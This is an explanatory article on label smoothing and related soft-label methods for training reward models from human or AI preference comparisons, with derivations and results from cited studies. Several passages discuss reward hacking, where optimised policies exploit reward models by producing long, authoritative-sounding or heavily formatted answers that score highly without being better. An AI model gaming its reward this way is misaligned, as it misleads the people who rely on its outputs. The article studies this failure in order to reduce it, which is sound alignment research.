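# Data smoothing and data augmentation as regularisers for preference-based reward learning

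## How reward models learn from comparisons, and two ways they fail

Preference-based reward learning trains AI systems on judgements about which of two outputs is better. People, or AI systems standing in for them, compare pairs of outputs. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any single output a numerical score, so that preferred outputs score higher. Another model, the policy, then learns to produce outputs that score highly. The method suits qualities that people can recognise more easily than define, such as tact or clarity.

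The reward model is the weak point of preference-based training because developers fit it to a finite number of comparisons, some of them mistaken, and then train the policy to maximise its score, whether or not that score is right. Data smoothing and data augmentation are two families of techniques that change the reward model's training data to limit this problem. Smoothing replaces a hard label (output A is better) with a soft label (output A is better with a probability of, say, 90%). Augmentation adds training pairs made by altering or recombining existing ones. Both are regularisers, which are changes to training that restrict or bias what a model learns in order to reduce its error on new data.

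### Comparisons, scores and the loss

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a label saying which one the annotator preferred. Annotators can also rank several outputs at once, which gives a pair for every two outputs ranked. Annotators for OpenAI's InstructGPT models ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

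To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each output i has a hidden strength p_i, and a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p_i = exp(r_i), gives

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Only differences between scores matter, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. A difference of 0 gives each option a 50% chance of being preferred, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

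Maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting the scores, picks those that make the observed choices most probable. Let d be the margin, the score of the preferred output minus the score of the other. The cross-entropy loss for one pair is then

loss = −log σ(d) = log(1 + e^(−d)).

The loss −log σ(d) is 0.69 at a margin d of 0, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3, and it never reaches zero. Its slope, −σ(−d), approaches zero as the margin grows but is always negative, so no finite margin minimises the loss for a pair that occurs once with a hard label. If annotators compare the same two outputs many times and disagree, the total loss is lowest at a finite margin, where σ(d) equals the majority's share of the votes.

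### From scores to a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy produces n outputs, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimisation, which researchers usually measure by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original policy π₀ to the new policy π. This is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over outputs y drawn from π. For best-of-n sampling, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and about 10 for 60,000.

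Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so that the policy maximises the average of r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)]. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting policy, π₀.

Direct preference optimisation drops the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs. It keeps the loss −log σ(d), but d is now β times the difference in log[π(y)/π₀(y)] between the preferred output and the other.

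For mathematics and code, developers now use verifiable rewards instead of preference reward models, with a unit test or an answer checker deciding whether the output is correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) leaves to preference training the style of an answer and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". Developers often combine the two kinds of reward. The last stage of training for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, for instance, used verifiable rewards on reasoning problems and preference reward models for general polish. Reward models also filter training data and rerank candidate answers. Some developers instead prompt a language model to act as judge, though Lambert reports that such judges tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on reward-model benchmarks. He also observes that most reward models have no regularisation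 beyond the standard loss, so smoothing and augmentation are additions to common practice.

### Overfitting and overoptimisation

A reward model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training pairs, so that its loss on unseen pairs rises while its training loss keeps falling. Overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, happens later, when a policy is optimised against the reward model and its reward-model score keeps rising while its true quality falls. A held-out set of comparisons is enough to detect overfitting, but detecting overoptimisation requires an optimised policy and an independent measure of its quality.

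Early reports of overfitting concerned the number of epochs, or passes over the data. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model tended to overfit after one epoch. When they shuffled all their pairs together, it overfit within a single epoch, because a response ranked against eight others could appear in eight separate updates. Putting all the pairs from a prompt into one update removed this overfitting and improved both accuracy and loss on validation data. Training for one epoch became the custom, and *HelpSteer3* (2025), which presents a dataset of human feedback and edits, followed it to avoid overfitting even though its preference data was fairly small.

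The pattern has exceptions. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of response length in this kind of training, reports one analysis in which evaluation accuracy did not fall significantly over five epochs of reward-model training. Both findings can hold because accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, while the loss also depends on its size. A model that grows overconfident on the pairs it gets wrong will therefore show a rising loss at constant accuracy.

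For overoptimisation, the standard evidence comes from experiments with a gold reward model, a stronger reward model that stands in for true human preference. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of optimisation, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave that role to a model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the output it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on these labels, holding back a tenth for testing, and then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking both scores. The proxy score went on climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With k for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

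k(a − bk) for best-of-n, and k(a − b log k) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at k = a/2b. The researchers chose its form using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000, so it was a genuine prediction.

Training the reward model for four epochs instead of one did not change the gold score, but training it for one epoch on four times as many comparisons raised the score substantially. A KL penalty raised the proxy score attainable at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score, so its effect resembled stopping early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) repeated the set-up with open models and mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement among annotators. There,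 a KL penalty alone could eliminate overoptimisation, but only at a weight that greatly reduced performance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall under direct preference optimisation and related methods, which do not use a separate reward model.

A lower held-out loss does not always make a reward model safer to optimise. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for it. The 2023 version of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* contains a counterexample. Among its 44-million-parameter reward models, which differed only in random seed, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did.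 The most likely explanation is that large differences in loss, such as those from more data or bigger models, predict robustness, but small ones do not. A slight improvement in held-out loss from a regulariser is therefore not evidence that the reward model is safer to optimise.

### Three options and one unlucky label

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates both failures with an example small enough to work by hand. Three options have true rewards 1, 0 and 0, and annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so option 1 beats each of the others with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons of options 1 and 2 but only one of options 1 and 3.

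Option 1 wins about 731 of the thousand comparisons, so maximum likelihood estimates its reward to be about log(731/269) = 1.0 higher than option 2's, which matches the true difference. The standard error is about 0.07.

Option 3 is compared only once, with option 1, so its score appears in only one term of the loss, −log σ(d). Option 1 wins that comparison with probability 0.73, and the loss then keeps falling as option 3's score decreases toward minus infinity. If option 3 wins instead, which happens with probability 0.27, maximum likelihood pushes its score toward plus infinity.

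The reward model overfits whichever option won. Suppose training stops once the margin on that lone pair reaches 10. If option 3 won, the expected loss on a fresh comparison of options 1 and 3 is about 7.3, compared with 0.58 for the true scores. If option 1 won, the expected loss is about 2.7, because the model assigns almost no probability to a result that happens 27% of the time. Overoptimisation follows only if option 3 won, because an optimiser that takes the highest score then picks option 3 and gets a true reward of 0.

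A KL penalty does not prevent this failure. In this setting, the exact solution to the penalised problem is a policy π(y) proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Suppose the starting policy picks each of the three options a third of the time, which gives a true reward of 0.33, and the learned scores for the options are 1, 0 and 10. At β = 1, the optimised policy picks option 3 in 99.98% of cases. Even at β = 10, a far heavier penalty, it picks option 3 in 56% of cases, and the true reward drops to 0.23. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but in this example any movement lowers the true reward.

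A milder error reproduces the shape of the gold-reward curves. If option 3's score is only 1.2, just above option 1's, then weakening the penalty at first raises the true reward, to 0.39 near β = 0.7, because the policy is mostly shifting probability away from option 2. As β falls further, option 3 gains probability at option 1's expense, and the true reward drops to 0.12 by β = 0.1.

Held-out accuracy would barely reflect this failure. In a test set with the same mix of comparisons, one pair in 1,001 compares option 1 with option 3, and getting that pair backwards lowers expected accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points, even though the policy loses all the available reward.

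Zhu and colleagues also prove a general version for any number n of comparisons above 500, where each comparison involves option 3 with probability 1/n. With probability at least 0.09, the maximum-likelihood scores have an expected loss that exceeds the loss of the true scores by an arbitrarily large amount, and a policy that follows them without restraint picks a worthless option. The figure is lower than 0.27 because the number of comparisons with option 3 is now random, and is exactly one only about 37% of the time. Adding more options increases the risk. If ten worthless options have each been compared with option 1 once, the chance that at least one of them won is about 96%, and one such win is enough for an optimiser to pick a worthless option. Maximum likelihood does converge to the true scores with enough comparisons of every pair, so the failure comes from data that is finite and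 unevenly spread.

### Variance and bias

The error with option 3 is an example of variance, which is error caused by having too few labels or labels that are too noisy. It would change if annotators labelled the data again, and it shrinks as labels accumulate. Real labels are noisy enough for this to matter. The labellers who produced training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed 72.6% of the time, and Coste and colleagues put the typical range at 60 to 75%.

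Collecting more labels reduces variance, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reran the gold-reward experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that best-of-n could reach grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well; √M and M fitted much worse. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. The trend also held when labels were drawn from the Bradley-Terry model with enough noise that a third of them contradicted the gold ranking.

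Aouad and colleagues derive the slow growth from a model in which the true rewards of different outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and the best of these lies at most about √(2 log(2M)) standard deviations above the mean. No method of fitting the labels can select a better output. A regulariser can bring a reward model closer to this limit, but it could raise the limit only by supplying information that the labels lack.

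Bias is error in the labels themselves. Suppose option 2 in the example is longer than option 1, and annotators swayed by length prefer it 60% of the time. A thousand comparisons would put option 2 ahead by about log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4, and a million would only make that wrong estimate more precise. An artefact is a feature, like length here, that predicts the label without making an output better. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their optimised policies produced very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), names an authoritative tone and formatting as features that reliably won annotators' approval and that policies still learn to produce, exploiting reward models.

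Gold-reward experiments cannot detect this sort of error because they treat the gold model's judgements as the truth. If the gold model favours long answers, then long answers are better by definition. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their setup has no gap between labels and human intent. Zhu and colleagues attribute both overfitting and overoptimisation to variance, but allow that bias may also contribute.

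Smoothing mainly reduces variance. A soft label gives the loss a minimum at a finite margin, so one comparison can no longer push a score to infinity. In the length example, though, softening every label equally would shrink option 2's lead but leave it in front, so an optimiser would still pick it. Augmentation can address both sources of error. Extra pairs give the reward model more data to average over, and pairs constructed so that the longer output loses as often as it wins break the correlation between length and preference, which more labels from the same annotators would only reinforce.

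## Label smoothing at a fixed rate

When annotators have compared a pair only once, training on a hard label never stops widening the margin. Label smoothing gives the margin a point at which to stop widening. The developer picks a rate e between 0 and 0.5, then sets the preferred output's target probability to 1 − e instead of 1 and the other output's to e instead of 0. The same rate applies to every pair, regardless of how close the outputs are or how many times annotators compared them.

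### A linear charge on the margin

The cross-entropy loss for a smoothed label weights the two possible outcomes by their new probabilities:

loss = −(1 − e) log σ(d) − e log σ(−d).

Since σ(−d) = exp(−d)·σ(d), the second logarithm equals log σ(d) − d. Substituting gives

loss = −log σ(d) + e·d.

Smoothing therefore keeps the original loss and adds a charge proportional to the margin. The slope of the new loss is σ(d) − (1 − e), which is zero where σ(d) = 1 − e, at

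d = ln((1 − e)/e).

Training pushes the two scores apart when their difference is below that margin and pulls them together when it is above. The margin is 4.60 at e = 0.01, 2.94 at e = 0.05 and 2.20 at e = 0.1. The loss at the margin isn't zero (it is about 0.20 at e = 0.05) and varies with e, so training losses at different rates are not comparable.

If annotators compare the same two outputs many times and a share q of them prefer the first, the smoothed loss is lowest where σ(d) = e + (1 − 2e)q. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024) derive an equivalent formula in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*. Smoothing moves every probability towards one half by a fraction 2e of its distance from one half, so at e = 0.05 a true preference of 73.1% becomes 70.8%. This introduces bias, but it also reduces the effect of random variation in the labels. The variance they contribute to each training step is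 multiplied by (1 − 2e)², which is 0.81 at e = 0.05. At e = 0.5 the labels would contribute no variance, but the model would also learn nothing from them.

Smoothing never changes which output scores higher when a pair is considered alone, so any gain in held-out accuracy must come from the parameters that pairs share. Under hard labels, a large network can keep lowering its loss on pairs it already ranks correctly by widening the gap between their scores, using any features that separate the training pairs, including accidental ones. With smoothing, widening the gap beyond a fixed cap no longer lowers the loss.

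### The three-option example with smoothed labels

In the example with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, annotators compared option 3 with option 1 only once. If option 3 won, smoothing at e = 0.05 stops its lead at 2.94. The expected loss on a fresh comparison of the two is then 2.2, compared with 7.3 at a lead of 10. If option 1 won, the expected loss is 0.84 rather than 2.7. The true scores would give 0.58, so smoothing removes most of the excess loss in both cases.

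Label smoothing does not correct the optimiser's choice. Option 3 still has the highest score after its lucky win, so an optimiser that takes the maximum still gets a true reward of 0. Raising the rate doesn't help, because the winner of a lone comparison still scores higher than the loser at any rate e below 0.5.

A KL penalty works better on the smoothed scores. A policy that starts from an even split picks option 3 in 93% of cases at β = 1 and 41% at β = 10, compared with 99.98% and 56% for the unsmoothed scores. At β = 10, smoothing raises the true reward from 0.23 to 0.31, but no value of β brings it above the starting policy's 0.33, because option 3's lead over option 1 is larger than option 1's lead over option 2.

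A fixed rate also ignores how much evidence supports a score. If a fourth option has a true reward of 4 and annotators compare it with option 1 a thousand times, it wins about 953 of those comparisons, and smoothing sets its lead at 2.28. Option 3, with one lucky win, leads by 2.94 and ranks above option 4. A rate high enough to limit option 3's score would also compress the well-measured scores, which is one reason to set the rate separately for each pair.

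Capping the score gap between each compared pair does not limit the overall range of scores. If A beat B once and B beat C once, smoothing at e = 0.05 puts A 5.89 above C. An optimiser can exploit that gap, even though no annotator compared A with C.

### Log-odds that no longer add up

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the margin between two outputs is the log-odds of preferring one to the other, log[P/(1 − P)], and these margins add up across pairs. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, then A leads C by 4. Smoothing compresses large margins more than small ones, so the smoothed margins no longer add up this way.

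| Pair | True margin | True preference | Smoothed preference (e = 0.05) | Smoothed log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 88.1% | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| B over C | 2 | 88.1% | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| A over C | 4 | 98.2% | 93.4% | 2.65 |

The first two log-odds sum to 3.36, not 2.65, so no set of three scores can reproduce all the smoothed probabilities. With unlimited comparisons spread equally over the three pairs, training converges to compromise scores that put A 1.53 above B and 3.05 above C. The margin between A and C is slightly over the supposed cap of 2.94. A different mix of comparisons would produce different scores, even with unlimited data. Maximum likelihood with hard labels does not have this defect when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

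The compression can reverse a ranking. Suppose A leads B by 5, C leads B by 2.5 and D leads C by 2.4, so A is truly 0.1 better than D. Annotators compare only those three pairs, many times each. At e = 0.05, the three margins shrink to 2.82, 2.01 and 1.95, which puts D 1.13 above A. Such reversals require some pairs with large margins, because smoothing at this rate multiplies all margins up to about 1 by roughly 0.9, and uniform rescaling preserves the order.

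### Random-answer mixing

Label smoothing is easy to confuse with a method that uses the same constants. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots from people's comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Half of those random answers favour each clip, so the predicted probability becomes 0.9σ(d) + 0.05, and the loss is

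−log(0.9σ(d) + 0.05).

They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate, even when one clip is far better, whereas the plain logistic formula implies that mistakes disappear as the difference between the clips grows.

Smoothing at e = 0.05 applies the same 0.9 and 0.05 to the label that mixing applies to the prediction. The mixing loss cannot exceed −log 0.05, about 3.0, however strongly the scores contradict a label, so mixing limits the damage from a wrong label that many other labels contradict. At a margin of −6 the mixing loss is 2.95, while the smoothed loss is 5.70 and keeps rising as the margin falls. But the mixing loss also keeps falling as the margin grows, so it sets no cap on the margin, and option 3's lone win would still send its score to infinity. Smoothing limits the damage from a label like this one, which no other label contradicts.

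Christiano and colleagues say that the adjustment helped in early experiments. Their published ablations remove the ensemble of reward models, the penalty on large weights and several other components, but not the 10% assumption, so its contribution is unknown.

### Correcting for flipped labels

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from a similar assumption, that each label has a known probability e of being the wrong way round. They look for a loss that, averaged over the flips, equals the loss on clean labels. Writing L(d) for −log σ(d), their answer is

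[(1 − e)·L(d) − e·L(−d)]/(1 − 2e) = −log σ(d) − e·d/(1 − 2e).

The extra term has the opposite sign to the one in label smoothing, so it rewards a wider margin instead of penalising it. With k = e/(1 − 2e), a correct label contributes L(d) − k·d with probability 1 − e, and a flipped one contributes L(−d) + k·d with probability e. Since L(−d) = L(d) + d, the average is L(d) + e·d − (1 − 2e)k·d, which equals L(d) because the last two terms cancel.

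Smoothing in effect adds flips to the data, and the correction removes them, so for a pair that annotators compare many times the correction is the exact inverse of smoothing. If q is the observed share of comparisons in which option 1 beats option 2, smoothing changes it to e + (1 − 2e)q and the correction changes it to (q − e)/(1 − 2e). With e = 0.05 and q = 0.731, the margin is 0.89 with smoothing, 1.00 with hard labels and 1.13 with the correction.

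Random-answer mixing also gives 1.13 here. If labels really do flip at the assumed rate, mixing is maximum likelihood for noisy labels, and with enough comparisons its loss is lowest at the true margin, unlike the smoothed loss. Chowdhury and colleagues list bias as a drawback of both methods because neither loss averages to the clean one. Under those conditions, the bias in mixing affects the value of the loss but not the location of its minimum.

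The differences are clearest in how hard each loss pushes the margin upward (the negative of its slope) when e = 0.05:

| Margin d | Hard label | Label smoothing | Random-answer mixing | Noise correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Because the correction's push never drops below k, its loss on a single pair falls without limit, and a single wrong label drives a score upward faster than under hard labels. The method relies on correct labels outweighing flipped ones. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that its estimation error shrinks as data accumulates, but the proof assumes bounded parameters and comparisons that cover the relevant features well, and the three-option example lacks that coverage. They also show that the correction needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times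 as many comparisons as it would with clean data, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

Conservative DPO applies the label-smoothed loss to direct preference optimisation. With β = 0.1 and e = 0.1, training on a single pair stops when the two outputs' log-probability ratios differ by 22. Chowdhury and colleagues credit the method to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell and show that its loss is an upper bound on the random-answer mixing loss. Smoothing can therefore be derived as an approximation from the assumption of flipped labels, but the approximation loses the feature that made mixing tolerant of contradicted labels.

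### Choosing the rate

Published noise rates can overstate the share of wrong labels, so setting e to one of them can shrink margins too much. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on preference training with noisy labels, cites many studies that found noise levels of 20–40%, with both human and AI annotators. Used as e, those rates would cap margins somewhere between 1.39 and 0.41. But *ROPO* counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. The Bradley-Terry model already gives an ambiguous preference a small margin, and counting the same ambiguity as error would shrink that margin a second time.

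Published rates also follow two conventions. Some researchers blend the label with an even split, as in 0.9y + 0.05, and may call this 10% smoothing even though e is 0.05. Others report e directly.

### Smoothing against known label noise

Chowdhury and colleagues tested smoothing and their correction with labels they had corrupted themselves. A GPT-2 model completed the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, higher for more positive reviews. The researchers kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, trained on 10,000 of them and flipped 40% of the labels at random. They then trained policies in two ways, by direct preference optimisation and by reinforcement learning against a separate reward model. The average true rewards at the end were as follows:

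| Training method | Clean labels | 40% flipped | 40% flipped, smoothing | 40% flipped, correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The researchers conclude that smoothing could not mitigate the noise and say that the results with reward models were similar. Their figures support that conclusion only for direct preference optimisation. With a separate reward model, smoothing recovered 0.09 of the 0.21 lost to noise.

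The size of the margins may explain the difference. If the smoothing rate matched the flip rate of 0.4, the target for an average pair was 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 52%, a margin of only 0.08. In direct preference optimisation, the margin measures how far the policy has moved, so tiny margins keep it close to its starting point. However, a reward model with uniformly small margins can still rank outputs correctly, and reinforcement learning can amplify small differences in score. The experiment also suited the correction unusually well, since the flips were frequent, random and equally likely for every pair.

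On a dataset of real preferences about helpful and harmless answers, smoothing again did worse than plain direct preference optimisation. The researchers used another language model to compare the policy's answers with those that annotators had preferred, and measured how much each method raised the policy's win rate. The improvement for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was 45.8% with plain training, 39.2% with smoothing and 51.2% with the correction. The order was the same for GPT-2. The researchers chose e = 0.1 because it worked best for the correction and used it for smoothing too, so smoothing might have done better with a rate tuned for it.

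### Simulated teachers and a generative reward model

Results for reward models conflict more clearly. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark in which simulated teachers with various human failings compare clips of an agent's behaviour. One teacher always knows which clip has the higher true reward but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Lee and colleagues tried smoothing with this teacher on one task, making a simulated robot walk. They allowed the agent 500 comparisons and averaged the results over five runs. They used the soft label 0.9y + 0.05, which they credit to Christiano and colleagues (2017), although that method changed the prediction and not the label. The gains in the trained agent's true reward were "marginal", and Lee and colleagues conclude that smoothing is not effective against corrupted labels.

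Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *GRAM*, calling smoothing "critical" to training their reward model. GRAM is a generative reward model, a language model that reads two responses together and answers "A" or "B". It first learns to write pairs of responses, without preference labels, and then learns to predict which response people prefer, using a smoothing rate of e = 0.1 in this second stage. Wang and colleagues derive the same formula, −log σ(d) + e·d, but d is the difference between the language model's raw outputs for the tokens "A" and "B".

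Their results for a 3-billion-parameter model show how much smoothing added to accuracy. "Ordinary" smoothing is the standard technique, which presumably spreads probability over the model's whole vocabulary, while "two-label" smoothing spreads it over only "A" and "B". The figures are the percentages of pairs ranked correctly in test data from the training source (Unified-Feedback) and in a separate benchmark (RewardBench).

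| First stage | Smoothing | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 65.3 | 78.8 |
| No | Ordinary | 66.2 | 79.0 |
| No | Two-label | 66.7 | 80.2 |
| Yes | None | 68.4 | 82.1 |
| Yes | Ordinary | 69.1 | 82.5 |
| Yes | Two-label | 70.6 | 83.6 |

Two-label smoothing added 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points to accuracy. The standard error of each accuracy is about 1.5 points on the 1,000 Unified-Feedback pairs and 0.7 on the roughly 3,000 in RewardBench, so any one of these gains could be partly luck, though all are positive. "Critical" seems too strong for a gain of this size. The first stage mattered more, adding 3.3 points on RewardBench without smoothing.

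The best rate depended on the test. With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on Unified-Feedback peaked at 71.9% with e = 0.01, while accuracy on RewardBench peaked at 85.1% with e = 0.1. Heavier smoothing seems to have lowered accuracy somewhat on familiar data and raised it somewhat on unfamiliar data. That is a point in favour of heavier smoothing for policy training, because the policy's outputs drift away from the reward model's training data. But a developer who tuned e on held-out pairs from the training source would have chosen the lower rate.

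Wang and colleagues also trained policies against their 8-billion-parameter reward models and had GPT-4 judge the results. Without the first stage, ordinary smoothing raised the policy's win rate from 6.8% to 8.8%, or from 5.8% to 7.9% when adjusted for response length. The full GRAM model reached 12.6%, or 11.1% adjusted. The same smoothing had little effect on accuracy on held-out comparisons, adding 0.7 points on RewardBench and losing 0.8 on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If the gain in win rate is real, accuracy would have been a poor guide to smoothing's value for the policy. That gain remains uncertain because the researchers do not report how much results varied across training runs.

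### Why the two results differ

The B-Pref and GRAM results are compatible because the two tests differ in almost every way that should affect how well smoothing works. Lee and colleagues already had other protections against mistaken labels. They averaged three reward models and limited the score of each moment in a clip to between −1 and 1, so a mistaken label could not raise any state's score without limit. Their agent also kept asking for new comparisons as it learned, in ten rounds of 50, which gave the teacher chances to correct errors in the reward model that had led to bad behaviour. GRAM's labels, by contrast, all came from a fixed dataset.

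The smoothing rate in B-Pref was also low for the amount of noise. It assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which produces wrong answers 5% of the time, but the simulated teacher was wrong 10% of the time, which corresponds to e = 0.1. Lee and colleagues tried no other rate. But matching the teacher's error rate might have made little difference, because smoothing is a poor remedy for flipped labels. At a margin of −6, it reduces a contradicted label's push only from 1.00 to 0.95.

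GRAM's design avoids one of smoothing's drawbacks. A conventional reward model scores each output separately, so its log-odds for A over C must equal the sum of its log-odds for A over B and B over C. This constraint prevents it from matching smoothed labels exactly. GRAM evaluates each pair as a whole, without the constraint, so it can match them. To score a single response, GRAM uses the probability that the response beats a reference answer, averaged over both orders of presentation. An overconfident model would give nearly every good response a score close to 1. Keeping the probabilities near 0.9 may preserve distinctions that a policy can learn from. A conventional reward model doesn't need this benefit because its scores are unbounded.

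## Soft labels set pair by pair

A fixed smoothing rate of 0.05 sets a target of 95% for every preferred output, which fits some pairs badly. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates strong, ambiguous and incorrect preferences with three pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preferences between AI answers. In the first, a user asked for a singer's home address, and the annotator preferred a refusal to an answer that gave one. A target of 95% suits this pair. In the second, a user wanted help planning a running routine, and both answers only asked what the user had in mind, so 95% is far too high. In the third, a user asked how to study for a test, and the annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice, so the worse answer gets the 95% target.

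### Three readings of a 60–40 split

A soft label of 0.6 can mean that 60% of people prefer one output over the other, that the recorded label has a 40% chance of being wrong, or that the developer is 60% sure which output is better. If ten annotators split six to four on a pair, its soft label depends on which meaning the developer uses.

If six of ten votes favour the first item in a pair, the vote-share label is 0.6, and the loss is lowest at a reward margin of 0.41. Training on the ten votes as separate hard labels puts the minimum at the same margin. Vote shares therefore change the result only when the dataset would otherwise keep just the majority verdict.

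If annotators mistakenly pick the output they like less 10% of the time, a 60–40 record implies that 62.5% of them prefer the winner, because 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.6. Softening each vote to 0.9 moves the label the other way, to 58%. Label smoothing and Chowdhury and colleagues' noise correction conflict in the same way.

The developer's confidence that most people prefer the winner depends on the number of votes. If every vote share is equally plausible beforehand, six votes out of ten give a 73% chance that most people do, and 60 out of 100 give about 98%. Using these probabilities as labels would raise the margin from about 1.0 to 3.7, although the winner gets 60% of the votes in both cases.

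Only the vote share matches the Bradley-Terry model, but a share based on one vote is always 0 or 1. A simple remedy is to add one imaginary vote to each side, which is equivalent to label smoothing with e = 1/(n + 2) for a pair with n votes. A single win then gets a label of 67%, and six wins out of ten get 58%. In the three-option example, option 3's lucky win puts it only 0.69 above option 1. A fourth option that won 953 of 1,000 comparisons leads by 2.99, so it now ranks above option 3, as it should. With a fixed rate of 0.05, it did not. Without the fourth option, an optimiser would still choose option 3.

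### Labels from votes and grades

Huang and colleagues point out that vote shares are scarce because most prompts appear only once or a few times in a preference dataset. In some datasets, one annotator instead grades how much better the preferred output is. A common recipe turns the grades "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better" into labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that these numbers are arbitrary. A grade also measures how strongly one person prefers an output, which need not match a vote share, since everyone might agree that one answer is slightly better.

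*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as a vote share but simulates the votes with a language model, PaLM 2-L. The label is the probability PaLM 2-L assigns to one answer being better, averaged over both orders of presentation. The paper also suggests an adjustment for known label noise, which would give 58% in the example above. This adjustment counts labelling errors twice if the votes already include them.

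The researchers argue that the usual soft-label loss makes poor use of such labels. For a label p, that loss pushes the margin d upward with strength p − σ(d), so it pulls the scores together once d is too large. Their alternative, geometric averaging, uses

loss = −log σ((2p − 1)·d).

Geometric averaging pushes the margin d outward with strength (2p − 1)·σ(−(2p − 1)·d). For a 60–40 pair (p = 0.6) at a margin of 0, this strength is 0.1, the same as under the usual loss. At a margin of 2, the usual loss pulls the margin back with strength 0.28, while geometric averaging still pushes it outward with strength 0.08. Under geometric averaging, a near tie therefore has little influence, but its margin has no upper limit.

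The researchers compared the losses in direct preference optimisation, where the policy itself supplies the margins. On a dataset of plans for everyday tasks, they measured how often PaLM 2-L preferred the policy's plan to a reference plan:

| Training loss | Against PaLM 2-L's plans | Against GPT-4's plans |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 83.2% | 66.2% |
| Usual soft-label loss | 76.0% | 35.7% |
| Geometric averaging | 85.5% | 72.4% |

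The usual soft-label loss predicted preference labels most accurately on average, even though it produced a worse policy. With hard labels, accuracy fell from 94.0% on pairs like those in training to 61.6% on pairs that included GPT-4's plans.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to greedy decoding, in which the policy always picks the most probable next word. Accurate margins can leave a common but mediocre answer as the most probable one, while exaggerated margins make a better answer more probable than it. A smaller KL weight has a similar effect, so tuning that weight might recover some of the loss. PaLM 2-L also supplied both the labels and the verdicts, so an answer that exploited its quirks would have counted as a win.

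### Agreement among reward models

When each pair has only one label, an ensemble of reward models can substitute for extra annotators. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs, shuffling the order for each model. They call the average margin across the models, μ, the strength of the preference. It was 9.16 for the refusal, 0.003 for the running questions and −5.86 for the study advice. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative strength, even though the models had trained on those labels.

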